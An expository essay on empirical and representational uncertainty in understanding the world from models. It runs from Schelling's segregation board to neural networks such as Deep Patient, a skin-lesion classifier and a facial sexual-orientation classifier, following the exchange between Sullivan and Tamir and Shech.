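# Empirical and representational uncertainty in learning about the world from a model

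## How a model can teach us about something other than itself

Empirical uncertainty and representational uncertainty are two kinds of doubt about what a scientist can learn from a model. Empirical uncertainty is doubt about whether a cause or feature the model is said to identify operates in the real world. Representational uncertainty is doubt about whether the model's data and internal workings represent what its user thinks they represent. The philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech drew the distinction in 2022, in a debate over whether trained neural networks can help people understand the phenomena the networks predict. That debate draws on older work about much simpler models.

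A model, in the sense used here, is something people study in place of its target, the real system or phenomenon they want to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives as standard examples the billiard ball model of a gas and the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. People reason about the billiard balls and then apply their conclusions to the gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* calls this "surrogative reasoning", a term it takes from the philosopher Swoyer.

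Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, describe a shipbuilder who makes a small model of a ship, investigates how it behaves, and then translates her findings into claims about the full-sized ship. Her translation draws on fluid mechanics as well as on the model, because resistance in the water does not grow in simple proportion to length. A conclusion can be true of the model but false of the target, in which case the error lies in the translation.

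### Schelling's board

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) asked how much racial separation could arise from households' own choices about their neighbours, without anyone organising it. He scattered two kinds of counter at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about 30% of the squares empty. A counter's neighbourhood was the eight squares around it, or fewer at the edge of the board.

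The philosopher Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the paper that Tamir and Shech were answering, uses a version of the model in which a counter moves to the closest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. (In Schelling's own version, it moves to the nearest empty square where enough of its neighbours would be of its own kind.) A counter with eight neighbours has to move if only two are of its own kind, which is 25%, but stays if three are. The player continues until no counter needs to move, and by then the counters have formed separate patches of each kind.

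In one run, Schelling required that at least half of each counter's neighbours be like it. At the start, 43 of the 138 counters fell short. By the end, sorting had raised the average share of like neighbours from about half to about four-fifths, and the share of counters with no unlike neighbours from about 10% to about 40%. Mixed arrangements can also satisfy every counter. If we ignore the empty squares, the alternating pattern of a chessboard would give each counter four like neighbours and four unlike ones. But the moves do not lead there, because each move changes two neighbourhoods. A counter that leaves takes a like neighbour away from nearby counters of its own kind, and where it arrives it adds an unlike neighbour for counters of the other kind. Some of these counters then fall short and move too.

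Schelling called the segregation "slight" when the demand was for about one-third and "striking" when it was for one-half, whereas in Sullivan's summary a 30% rule produces a segregated board. Rounding explains some of the difference, since a counter with eight neighbours needs three to meet a 30% rule but needed only two in the run that Schelling described as one-third. For the philosophical argument, it matters only that a fairly mild demand can produce much more separation than any single counter requires.

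### Possible causes and actual causes

This result is about counters, and it becomes a claim about cities only once someone says what the pieces represent. On Sullivan's reading, the two kinds of counter represent people of different races, the empty squares represent houses that are ready to move into, and the rule for moving represents a preference for neighbours of one's own race. Interpreted this way, the board shows how a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism.

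Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. It describes how something could come about, without evidence that it actually came about that way. A how-actually explanation gives the causes that were really at work. In *Link Uncertainty and ML*, a set of slides from 2022, Sullivan separates three questions about Schelling's model. The first is how the algorithm works, and the rules are enough to answer it. The second is how segregation could occur without institutional racism, and answering it takes the rules plus the key. The third is why so many real populations are segregated. The board is not enough to answer this one, because we also need evidence about whether real households have such preferences and act on them. Sullivan calls a lack of this kind of evidence "link uncertainty."

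Schelling did not claim that his mechanism accounted for most of the segregation we see, and he named organised exclusion and the economic sorting of rich from poor as processes he had left out. He also ran a version in which the counters were indifferent to the other kind and needed only three neighbours like themselves in the eight surrounding squares. The board ended up about as segregated as when each counter demanded that half its neighbours be like it. Since two different motives can produce nearly the same map, a segregated map is poor evidence for either of them, and even poorer evidence that preferences, rather than landlords and banks, caused the segregation.

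Nobody tested the model against survey data on a serious scale for about twenty years. In *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation*, the geographer William Clark (1991) used several surveys to work out what racial mixtures people would accept. The resulting schedules had a different mathematical form from the one Schelling had supposed, but they supported his view that stable integration was unlikely. In *Residential preferences and residential choices in a multiethnic context*, Clark (1992) found that four ethnic groups in the Los Angeles area strongly preferred neighbours of their own group. Because people may not answer candidly about race, he also compared their stated preferences with their actual choices. The two often matched, but households that claimed no preference still largely chose neighbourhoods of their own race.

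Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, later reported survey answers of this kind alongside a simulation. Los Angeles residents filled in an ideal neighbourhood on a small grid around their own house. The share who wanted at least three of the eight adjacent homes to belong to their own group ranged from 60% of black respondents to 75% of Asian respondents. The simulation had three groups of about equal size, and households also cared about housing quality and the area's income. Segregation stayed low when each household wanted 20% of its neighbours to be from its own group and became high when it wanted 40%. This is because a neighbourhood that mirrors the city is one-third each group, which satisfies a household that wants 20% but not one that wants 40%.

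I think most readers would say that this gets us part of the way to a how-actually explanation, and Sullivan herself speaks only of "limited evidence". The surveys make it credible that the preferences exist, but it is a further claim that they produced the segregation of any given city. Clark and Fossett concede that it is hard to isolate a single cause using data from outside an experiment. They add that the measured effect of a factor depends on which others are active, so a factor that can look large when simulated alone usually looks small when simulated with others. Stated preferences are also hard to interpret. *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences?*, a study of where people want to live, search and end up, observes that many Americans express a wish for diversity but live mostly among their own race. It points out that they may be overstating the wish to please the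 interviewer, or that other considerations may outweigh it when they look for a home.

One can also admire the how-possibly explanation and reject the how-actually one. The notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says that it has "absolutely nothing to do" with the origins of racial segregation as practised in America. This need not contradict Clark, whose evidence is about what keeps present patterns in place.

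Nobody in this argument disputes what a counter stands for, because Schelling stipulated it. He could have stipulated something else, and he remarked that the same analysis would apply to boys and girls or to officers and enlisted men. A critic can object that the board leaves out too much, but cannot discover that a counter really stood for something else. The stipulation also made Clark's tests possible. Because the rule refers to the share of one's neighbours who belong to one's own group, Clark knew what to ask people about. Whether the preference operates in real cities remained open.

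### A model whose parts nobody has labelled

A neural network is a model of a very different kind, because its builders do not write the rule that it follows. Suppose they want one that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves. The inputs are numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. These go to a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function:

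*activation* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights and *b* the bias. One common choice of *f* leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, the brightness of a pixel and of the pixel to its right, with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of zero. If the brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.2, the activation is 0.7. If both are 0.5, it is zero. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is −0.7, so the activation is again zero. The unit is therefore active only where the picture gets darker from left to right, which makes it a crude detector of one kind of edge.

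Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, up to an output layer, which here gives scores for "dog" and "wolf". The layers between input and output are called hidden layers only because of their position, and anyone with a copy of the network can print out their values. A network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of weights or more.

I chose the weights in the example above so that the unit would detect an edge, but in practice training sets them. The weights usually start out random. The builders feed in photographs that people have labelled, compare the output with the label, and use backpropagation to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. They then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over many photographs. Afterwards they test the network on held-out photographs, which were not used in training. A good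 score is a reason to expect good scores on new photographs, provided they resemble the old ones.

The builders choose how many layers the network has, how many units are in each layer, which function the units apply, and how to encode the photographs. They also fix the meaning of the inputs, which are pixels, and of the outputs, which are the labels that people gave. They don't assign meanings to the units in between, so nobody decides, for example, that the fortieth unit in the sixth layer stands for pointed ears.

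That unit's activation is an internal feature, meaning any quantity computed inside a model. Internal features often have a natural interpretation. Sullivan describes a standard image classifier in which early layers pick out lines and edges and later ones pick out progressively more abstract arrangements. Suppose a zoologist notices that a certain unit is active for most wolves and few dogs, and takes it to stand for muzzle shape. Muzzle shape is then the intended feature, which is the feature of the world that the user takes the internal feature to stand for.

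The zoologist may be mistaken, because the network may have relied on a proxy feature, one that goes along with the intended feature in the data. Sullivan mentions a dog-and-wolf classifier that relied on the snow in the background and a tank classifier that relied on the time of day. If wolves stand in snow in the held-out photographs as in the training photographs, the network will pass its test and the zoologist will get no warning.

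Even with every weight of the network in a file, she may be unable to tell whether the muzzle or the snow produced its classification of a given photograph. The difficulty is opacity, the extent to which a model's users cannot know how it produces its outputs. Schelling's board is also slightly opaque, as Sullivan points out, because no one can foresee which counters will move or what the final pattern will be. But its users still know what each counter represents, whereas a user who cannot follow the network's computation may also not know what the quantities in it represent.

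So the zoologist who hopes to learn from her network how wolves differ from dogs needs to find out whether muzzle shape really distinguishes the two animals, and whether that unit in the network represents muzzle shape.

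## Sullivan's view: one link, secured by evidence from outside the model

Sullivan argues that scientists who use neural networks need not give up understanding for better predictions. Her claim conflicts with a view many philosophers of science hold, that simple models give us more understanding than complicated ones, partly because it seems that we have to understand a model before it can help us understand anything else. On Sullivan's view, the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, which she defines as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between the model and its target. She thinks opacity is a much smaller obstacle, and often not one at all.

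The link connects the causes or dependencies that a model picks out with those at work in the target. Link uncertainty comes in degrees because the evidence can vary in amount and quality. Each field sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. For a medical model, Sullivan suggests going outside the original model to clinical trials, studies that follow patients for years, or further statistical models that test whether the result holds up.

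Schelling's board fits this pattern. On Sullivan's account, it did not explain any actual city until Clark's surveys provided some evidence about households, and nobody understood the board itself any better by then.

### Black boxes inside a model

Sullivan speaks of an implementation black box when someone knows what a step in a model does but not how the computer carries it out. Her example is the factorial. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so 4! is 24. A programmer can compute it in two ways:

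Recursive: 4! = 4 × 3! = 4 × (3 × 2!) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1!)) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) = 24

Iterative: 1 × 1 = 1, then 1 × 2 = 2, then 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24

The recursive program puts off every multiplication until it reaches 1, so the computer has to keep a list of those still to be done. The iterative program multiplies as it goes and stores only the running product and a counter. The computer passes through different states, but the two programs give the same output for every input. So a climate scientist whose model includes factorials can explain a weather pattern without knowing which program computed them.

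The implementation sometimes matters. An engineer who wants to check the state of a calculation halfway through has a reason to prefer the iterative program, because her question is about the implementation itself. The implementation would also matter if low-level details changed the high-level result. In Schelling's model they do not, since the board segregates regardless of which programming language we use or which counter moves first.

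Sullivan makes one large exception, for models whose inputs and outputs are all we know. Suppose we knew only that Schelling's model takes in a randomly mixed board and produces a segregated one. We could not use it to explain segregation in terms of individual preferences, because we would not know that preferences played any part in the model. But how much a black box hides depends partly on what its user already knows. A black box that computes factorials does no harm to someone who already knows what a factorial is.

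She holds that neural networks do not fall under this exception, because their builders know how they designed, trained and tested them. The builders can also produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to the network's output. Such a map could expose the classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves, and she says this classifier would be unsuitable. She grants that these maps are only approximate and that much of the computation stays hidden, but she thinks they show enough of the network's high-level workings to "open the door" to understanding its target.

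This is a real condition on the inside of the model, though she thinks scientists can meet it fairly easily. She holds that once we have a general idea of how a network works, further detail about its weights adds little to our understanding of the target, whereas further evidence about the target can add a great deal.

### Three networks with the same opacity

To support this, Sullivan compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque. She reasons that if we understand more with one than with another, their opacity cannot explain the difference.

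Her middle case is Deep Patient, which a group at Mount Sinai in New York built to predict disease from medical records. *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a stack of three denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input from a damaged copy. To do this, a network has to learn regularities in the data, such as which diagnoses and prescriptions tend to occur together. The group applied the method to the records of about 700,000 patients to produce a compressed numerical description of each patient, then used these descriptions to estimate how likely patients were to develop various diseases.

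The test covered 78 diseases and 76,214 patients, each of whom had at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and at least one new diagnosis in 2014. The review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* reports over 90% accuracy for predictions within one year and an improvement of up to 15% over other methods. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most patients do not develop most of the 78 diseases in any given year, so a program that always predicted "no" would usually be right. The improvement over other methods is better evidence that the network had found something useful.

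Joel Dudley, who helped build Deep Patient, said of such models that "we don't know how they work". Sullivan replies that Deep Patient can still provide a how-possibly explanation. It shows how one model could predict many diseases, and how someone could predict schizophrenia from past records alone. It does not show why a particular patient became ill, or why certain entries in the records are associated with a certain disease.

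The network had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its builders suspected that the reason was screening. Doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a patient's record does little to show who will develop it. Sullivan infers that for other diseases the network may rely partly on a doctor's decision to order a test. That decision would be a proxy feature. It could predict disease very well, because doctors order tests when they suspect something, but it would reflect their suspicions rather than how the disease develops. The inference is only suggestive, because the builders offered the screening explanation as a hypothesis. Sullivan thinks research is still needed on the correlations the network has found, and she expects it would allow the network to explain how diseases develop.

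Her most favourable case is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, which Esteva and colleagues published in 2017. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* describes how they took a network already trained to sort 1.28 million ordinary pictures into 1,000 categories and trained it further on skin images from a collection of 129,450.

Sullivan reports Esteva and colleagues' claim that their network did better than dermatologists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* gives a more modest assessment. When sorting lesions into malignant, benign and non-neoplastic (not a growth of either kind), the network was right 72.1% of the time and clinicians 65.78%. With nine categories, the figures were 55.4% and 54.15%, and the review rates the network and clinicians as comparable. *Enhanced classifier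 training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* adds that Esteva and colleagues had not released their data or tested the network on a public benchmark, so nobody else could check the result.

Sullivan's argument depends on background knowledge, which is extensive in this case, and doesn't require the network to outperform anyone. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, and they rely on it when deciding whether to investigate further. A network that finds patterns in the appearance of moles is therefore using information that medicine has already connected to the disease. Sullivan concludes that the network can help doctors understand why a certain mole needs a biopsy and can point them to new visual patterns that deserve study. Because the training images showed mostly white skin, she restricts this conclusion to patients whom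 the network can classify reliably.

The least favourable case is a classifier that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built to identify sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They used 35,326 images of white Americans from a dating website whose users had stated whom they were looking for. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

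These success rates are for pairs that always contain one gay and one straight person, so they do not carry over to a crowd in which most people are straight. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) made this criticism, among others, in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. In such a crowd, even a modest error rate among the straight majority can produce more false identifications than true ones.

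Wang and Kosinski also wrote, in a passage that The Conversation quotes, that their results gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, same-sex orientation comes from the underexposure of male foetuses, or the overexposure of female ones, to androgens (male hormones). The theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. Sullivan thinks the results gave the theory no meaningful support. She allows that the classifier might show how someone could tell a person's declared orientation from a photograph, though she notes that some critics doubted even this. But she denies that it helps us understand where sexual orientation comes from.

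The three networks have roughly the same structure and opacity, but we can learn much more from some than from others. The more outside evidence connects a network to its target, the more we can learn from it, so Sullivan concludes that the evidence makes the difference. The inference is reasonable, but the three cases also differ in the questions asked. The question about moles is which ones need attention, while the other two are about how a disease or an orientation arises, which is much harder to answer. Sullivan would presumably reply that this is part of her view, because she holds that the question determines what evidence we need.

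Sullivan argues that outside evidence supports the model without replacing it. Surveys can show that people prefer neighbours of their own race, but we still need Schelling's board to see how mild preferences could produce a sharply divided city. Similarly, a doctor could use Deep Patient to explain a patient's risks once researchers had confirmed the patterns it found. Sullivan leaves open whether models in general are temporary tools that scientists discard when they know more.

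### What the sexual orientation classifier responds to

Sullivan's verdict on Wang and Kosinski depends partly on what their classifier had picked up, and later work tried to find out what that was.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell made an early attempt in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about things such as make-up, glasses and beards, then tried to guess orientation from the answers, using the same kind of pairs as Wang and Kosinski. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, their simplest rule was to guess that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and to toss a coin if both or neither did. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%, about the same as the classifier's 71% from one photograph.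 Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

The survey shows that differences in presentation are large enough to produce a score like the one the classifier achieved for women. It doesn't show that they produced the classifier's score, because it tested people's answers and not the classifier. The paper also gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier did better.

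Wang and Kosinski had argued against explanations of this kind by building a second classifier that used only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw. The outline of the face alone was enough to identify the gay man in 75% of pairs and the lesbian in 63%, and grooming can't easily change that outline. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that moving the camera easily changes how the outline appears. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. They suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below and straight women from above, which would produce the "masculine" and "feminine" shapes without any difference in the faces.

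Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, of people from many countries. He rebuilt both classifiers and added a third, which received only a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. An image as coarse as that has no recognisable eyes, nose or jaw. His results, as the percentage of pairs that each classifier got right, were:

| What the classifier received | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, three photos | Women, three photos |
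|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the face, through a deep network | 68% | 77% | 78% | 88% |
| Positions of points on the face | 62% | 72% | 68% | 81% |
| Five-by-five grid of colours | 63% | 72% | 63% | 82% |

With one photograph, the coloured squares did as well as the shape of the face. The outline of the face was among the best predictors for Wang and Kosinski but among the worst for Leuner. If the outline reflected a general effect of hormones, we would expect it to be about as useful in both sets of photographs, although the people in the two sets also differed in age and race.

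Some of Leuner's results count against the explanations that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had proposed. In his data, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, so he built a set with 1,969 photographs of men in each of the four combinations of orientation and facial hair, so that a beard was no longer a clue. The deep network's score for men hardly changed, at 67%, and it was also 67% when he balanced the set for glasses. He did not run a similar test for make-up, which might have mattered more, since the survey's best results came from questions about it.

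He also found only weak correlations between orientation and the angle of the head, the largest being 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to the side. This does not rule out the camera-angle explanation, because he had already discarded photographs taken from steep angles, and he tested each angle separately although a classifier could combine them. In another test, he used two portraits each of three people, who had changed their glasses, make-up or facial hair and the camera angle between portraits. Every classifier gave the same label to both portraits of each person, but three people are too few to support his conclusion that such changes make no difference.

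Leuner's classifiers may also have learned partly to tell one website from another. All the pictures of straight people came from one general dating site, while over 90% of the pictures of gay people that he downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for lesbians. He mentions that websites may compress images differently and that a classifier could detect this. He concludes that his results leave open how much of the classifiers' success comes from faces and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

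Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, took a more direct approach and covered up the faces. Wang could still classify orientation at a rate significantly above chance from the thin border of background left in each picture. Three numbers giving the brightness of each picture's red, green and blue were also informative. (When Leuner reduced each photograph to a single coloured pixel, which amounts to the same three numbers, his classifier did barely better than chance.) Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures on average than straight men, and gay people of both sexes were more likely to be wearing glasses.

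A strip of wall behind someone's head cannot show the effects of prenatal hormones on the jaw, so at least some of the information in these photographs has nothing to do with faces. Nobody has worked out how much of the original 91% came from this source. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski himself said that facial images contain many non-biological factors, such as self-presentation, image quality and head orientation.

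### Two complaints about one classifier

Sullivan makes two complaints about Wang and Kosinski's use of their classifier, and she counts both as link uncertainty. The first is that the classifier tracks grooming habits and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which have no relationship to androgens or to the shape of the face. For the second, she cites research that is evidence against the prenatal hormone theory and against any dependence between facial features and sexual orientation. She could have made this second complaint before anyone built the classifier.

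Better photographs might answer the first complaint but not the second. Even if someone photographed everyone from the same angle, in the same light and without make-up, and then showed that the classifier responded only to the width of the jaw, we would still need evidence that hormones in the womb affect both the jaw and sexual orientation. Similarly, users of a classifier that detected beards perfectly could still be wrong about why some men have them. Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men's fainter beards might come from low exposure to androgens. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men of that age, so the difference looks more like fashion than hormones.

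Suppose instead that biologists had confirmed the hormone theory beyond reasonable doubt. If the classifier worked by detecting eyeshadow and bright photographs, we would still learn nothing about hormones from it. Yet Sullivan's only stated requirement for the classifier to explain something is scientific evidence of a link between facial features and the origins of sexual orientation. That evidence would answer her second complaint, but it wouldn't rule out that the classifier was responding to eyeshadow.

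## Tamir and Shech's view: two links that can fail separately

Tamir and Shech trace problems like the one with the eyeshadow to an ambiguity in the phrase "link uncertainty".

In her original paper, Sullivan writes of "empirical evidence supporting the link that connects a model" to its target. This link could be between the causes that a model picks out and the causes at work in the world, or between the parts of the model and the things they are supposed to stand for. With a neural network, we need evidence for both connections. Schelling needed it only for the first, because he stipulated what the parts of his board stood for.

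### Two ways for the link to fail

Shech and Tamir (2023) distinguish "empirical link failures" from representational ones in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, the preprint of their chapter. In an empirical failure, the supposed cause or feature does not operate in the target. In a representational failure, the data or the internal features do not stand for what the user thinks they do. Empirical and representational uncertainty are doubts about whether the corresponding failure has occurred.

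Sullivan replies to the chapter in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, where she gives Tamir and Shech's full terms for the two doubts: "empirical justification uncertainty" and "unintended representational uncertainty". "Unintended" presumably excludes distortions that modellers choose. Schelling knew that moving house costs money and deliberately left the cost out of his model, which is different from a mismatch that nobody has noticed.

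Representational failures can arise before training begins. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* reports Tamir and Shech's example, the skin classifier built by Esteva and colleagues. The network accepts only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so Esteva and colleagues had to shrink the photographs, and the network processes each one as arrays of numbers for red, green and blue. Tamir and Shech suggest that this loss of similarity to real moles can undermine how well the model represents them. Sullivan disagrees, because she thinks a representation need not resemble its target. But shrinking a photograph can also remove information. If two sorts of mole differ only in a border detail finer than one pixel, the difference is missing from the shrunken data, and no amount of training will recover it.

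The data can also be adequate and the failure inside the network, as when the zoologist's unit responds to snow even though the photographs show every muzzle clearly.

Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction, though she suspects that it does not change how opacity relates to understanding. She accepts that some faults in the data, such as data leakage and confounding bias, raise link uncertainty. In data leakage, information about the answer slips into the inputs. In confounding, another factor affects both the feature and the outcome, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. She mentions both while discussing representation, but confounding seems to belong at least as much on the empirical side, since a user can know exactly which feature a network responds to and still be misled about whether that feature causes anything. One of her complaints about the dating-photograph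 classifier, that it tracks grooming, is also representational, while the other, that the hormone theory lacks support, is empirical.

The word "representation" is ambiguous here. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, points out that when AI researchers study how a network's architecture affects its "representations", they mean the activation patterns they observe in it. In that sense every network has representations, whether or not they stand for anything. Representational uncertainty concerns whether a given pattern also stands for a particular feature of the world.

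Freeborn (2026) later drew a distinction similar to Tamir and Shech's in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On his account, an agent understands a property of a target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" couple this model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. He lists the regularities and the coupling as separate conditions. However, he asks when a machine itself understands something, whereas Tamir and Shech ask what people can understand by using one. The terms are still unsettled, and Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes the exact nature of link uncertainty as "largely unexplored".

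Tamir and Shech say that their distinction clarifies how scientific background knowledge helps people understand things with machine learning. Perhaps each kind of uncertainty calls for different background knowledge. The medical knowledge about moles that Sullivan counts in the skin classifier's favour helps doctors judge whether certain patterns of pigment matter, but not which parts of a photograph affect the network's output. For that, they need to know things like how the photographs were taken, who labelled them, and what else is in the frame.

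Deep Patient's developers used this other kind of knowledge when they attributed the model's trouble with diabetes to routine screening, which is a fact about how medical records are produced. Someone who knew only the biology of diabetes would not have thought of this explanation.

### Which details can we ignore?

Tamir and Shech accept part of Sullivan's case against worrying about opacity. In a phrase Sullivan quotes, some details of how a model works do not matter "any more than drawing a map with red or blue ink matters". But a map also has a topology, which for a subway means which stations connect to which. Changing the ink leaves the map usable, but joining two stations that have no track between them will mislead passengers.

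They therefore distinguish implementation irrelevance, which covers the ink, from functionally approximate irrelevance, which covers cases where "varied details matter to the studied target". Sullivan credits Tamir and Shech with showing that even details that matter to the target can be irrelevant for understanding in various contexts.

The factorial programs help show what the term probably means. The recursive program and the iterative one compute exactly the same function, so the choice between them can't affect the answer to any question about factorials. By contrast, two neural networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, will usually compute slightly different functions, giving the same label to most photographs and different labels to a few. The differences between their weights change the output, but they can still be irrelevant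 for a given purpose if both networks approximate the same function closely enough for that purpose. In the same way, a passenger can rely on a map that wrongly omits a branch line if she isn't travelling on that line.

Tamir and Shech say that we have less need to know how a network makes its estimates if several interpretability methods, applied to that network, identify the same features as the most important. Sullivan agrees, and adds that researchers might also compare different models, or compare an opaque model with a transparent one.

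She does not agree that there are two kinds of irrelevance. In her example, a computer program draws a map of the New York subway. The finished map has to share the subway's relevant topology, and she never meant to suggest otherwise. But it makes no difference whether the program expresses that topology as points and lines or in mathematical notation. What counts as implementation also depends on the level at which we describe the program. Working out which stations connect is the goal of one part of the program, but only a means for the larger program that draws the map.

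She argues that relevance always depends on what we are trying to understand. Someone studying skin cancer can ignore the programming language a classifier is written in, but someone studying how classifiers behave in use may not be able to, because some languages rule out certain runtime problems. Even the ink on a subway map supports her argument, since many maps use colour to tell the lines apart.

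Sullivan seems right that we cannot sort details into relevant and irrelevant without fixing a target. But once we have fixed one, a map's ink still differs from a network's weights. We know in advance that the ink of an ordinary one-colour map will not send us to the wrong station, but we have no such assurance about two sets of trained weights. Two networks that nearly always agree may do so because they rely on the same features, or because they rely on different features that nearly always occur together. To find out which, we have to investigate what their internal features represent. So even if functionally approximate irrelevance is only a matter of degree, we may have to reduce representational uncertainty before we can tell whether we have a case of it.

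### What the network is supposed to help us understand

Tamir and Shech also hypothesize that people can use machine learning models to understand "the relationship(s) of features represented by the data". They call this the Target of Machine Learning hypothesis. They think it inappropriate to expect the models to provide causal explanations as well, such as why a certain feature is predictive.

The hypothesis fits the way people build neural networks. Schelling began with a supposed cause, whereas network builders begin with data and need no theory of why the inputs are correlated with the outputs. If a network that separates dogs from wolves relies on muzzle shape, it can help us understand that muzzle shape is correlated with species in the photographs. On Tamir and Shech's view, we should look to zoology, not the network, to explain why wolves have the muzzles they have.

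This lowers the empirical demand on a model considerably, because a relationship among features can be real without being causal, but it does not lower the representational demand. We cannot understand a relationship between features represented by the data unless we know which features they are. A zoologist who mistakes snow for muzzle shape, for example, has the relationship wrong. This may be partly why the two sides recommend looking in different places. Tamir and Shech argue that analysing a network's hidden layers directly can improve our understanding of the target and reveal how the network organises the relevant information, while Sullivan would rather look outside the network.

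Sullivan grants that the hypothesis is true in some contexts, but objects that it is "model centric" because it makes the model itself the thing to be understood, whereas scientists use relationships in data as a means to some further end. In earlier work with Insa Lawler, she argued that a model can induce an explanation without being one. A network might suggest that some feature is a cause, other researchers might then confirm it, and the resulting explanation, rather than the network, would give us understanding of the phenomenon. She adds that the hypothesis conflicts with the goals of many machine learning researchers and separates their models from the rest of model-based science.

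"Model centric" is perhaps not the best name for the fault. If muzzle shape correlates with species in ten thousand photographs, that is a fact about the photographs, whether or not anyone trains a network on them. But Sullivan's complaint still holds, since few zoologists care about a collection of photographs for its own sake. In practice, the two sides are also closer than they sound, since neither thinks that a trained network can establish a cause without help. They disagree about whether the causal explanation that researchers reach afterwards counts as something the network enabled us to understand.

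Shech and Tamir's reply closes the exchange. According to Khalifa, Lawler and Shech's *Introduction to the edited volume “Scientific Understanding and Representation”*, Shech and Tamir maintain that we should moderate our expectations of these models. They distinguish between the epistemic risk of drawing a false conclusion from a model and the practical risk of acting, or failing to act, on that conclusion. They argue that epistemic risk is neither exclusive to machine learning models nor especially problematic for them.

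### Why both links have to hold

People use networks to argue for causal claims, as Wang and Kosinski did, whether or not this is appropriate. The reconstruction below uses probabilities to show why such an argument is subject to both empirical and representational uncertainty.

Let *E* be the claim that feature *F* makes a difference to outcome *Y* in the target. Let *R* be the claim that internal feature *Z* stands for *F*. Suppose someone has already shown that the network's output depends on *Z*, which may be hard in practice. The user then infers from this dependence that *F* has an effect.

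This inference needs both *E* and *R*. If *E* is false, *F* makes no difference to *Y*, so nothing can show that it does. If *R* is false, the network relies on something other than *F*, and its success is not evidence about *F*. *F* might still make a difference to *Y*, in which case the user's belief about the world would be true, but the network would not have given her a reason to hold it.

The probability that both claims are true has a ceiling and a floor:

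P(*E*) + P(*R*) − 1 ≤ P(*E* and *R*) ≤ the smaller of P(*E*) and P(*R*)

The ceiling holds because any situation in which both claims are true is one in which each is true. The floor holds because the probability that at least one is true, P(*E*) + P(*R*) − P(*E* and *R*), cannot be more than 1. (If the floor is negative, we replace it with zero.) If *E* and *R* are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other, then P(*E* and *R*) = P(*E*) × P(*R*).

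Suppose a user starts out thinking that *E* has a probability of 0.6 and *R* a probability of 0.5. She could run a clinical trial that raises P(*E*) to 0.98, or have someone inspect the network closely enough to raise P(*R*) to 0.95, or do both:

| Evidence | P(*E*) | P(*R*) | Lowest possible P(*E* and *R*) | If independent | Highest possible P(*E* and *R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
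| Trial only | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Inspection only | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

After a nearly conclusive trial, the inference is still no better than a coin toss. A bigger trial would hardly help, because even certainty about *E* would only raise the joint probability to P(*R*), which is 0.50. Similarly, inspection cannot raise the joint probability above P(*E*). It does a little better than the trial here only because *R* was more doubtful than *E* to begin with.

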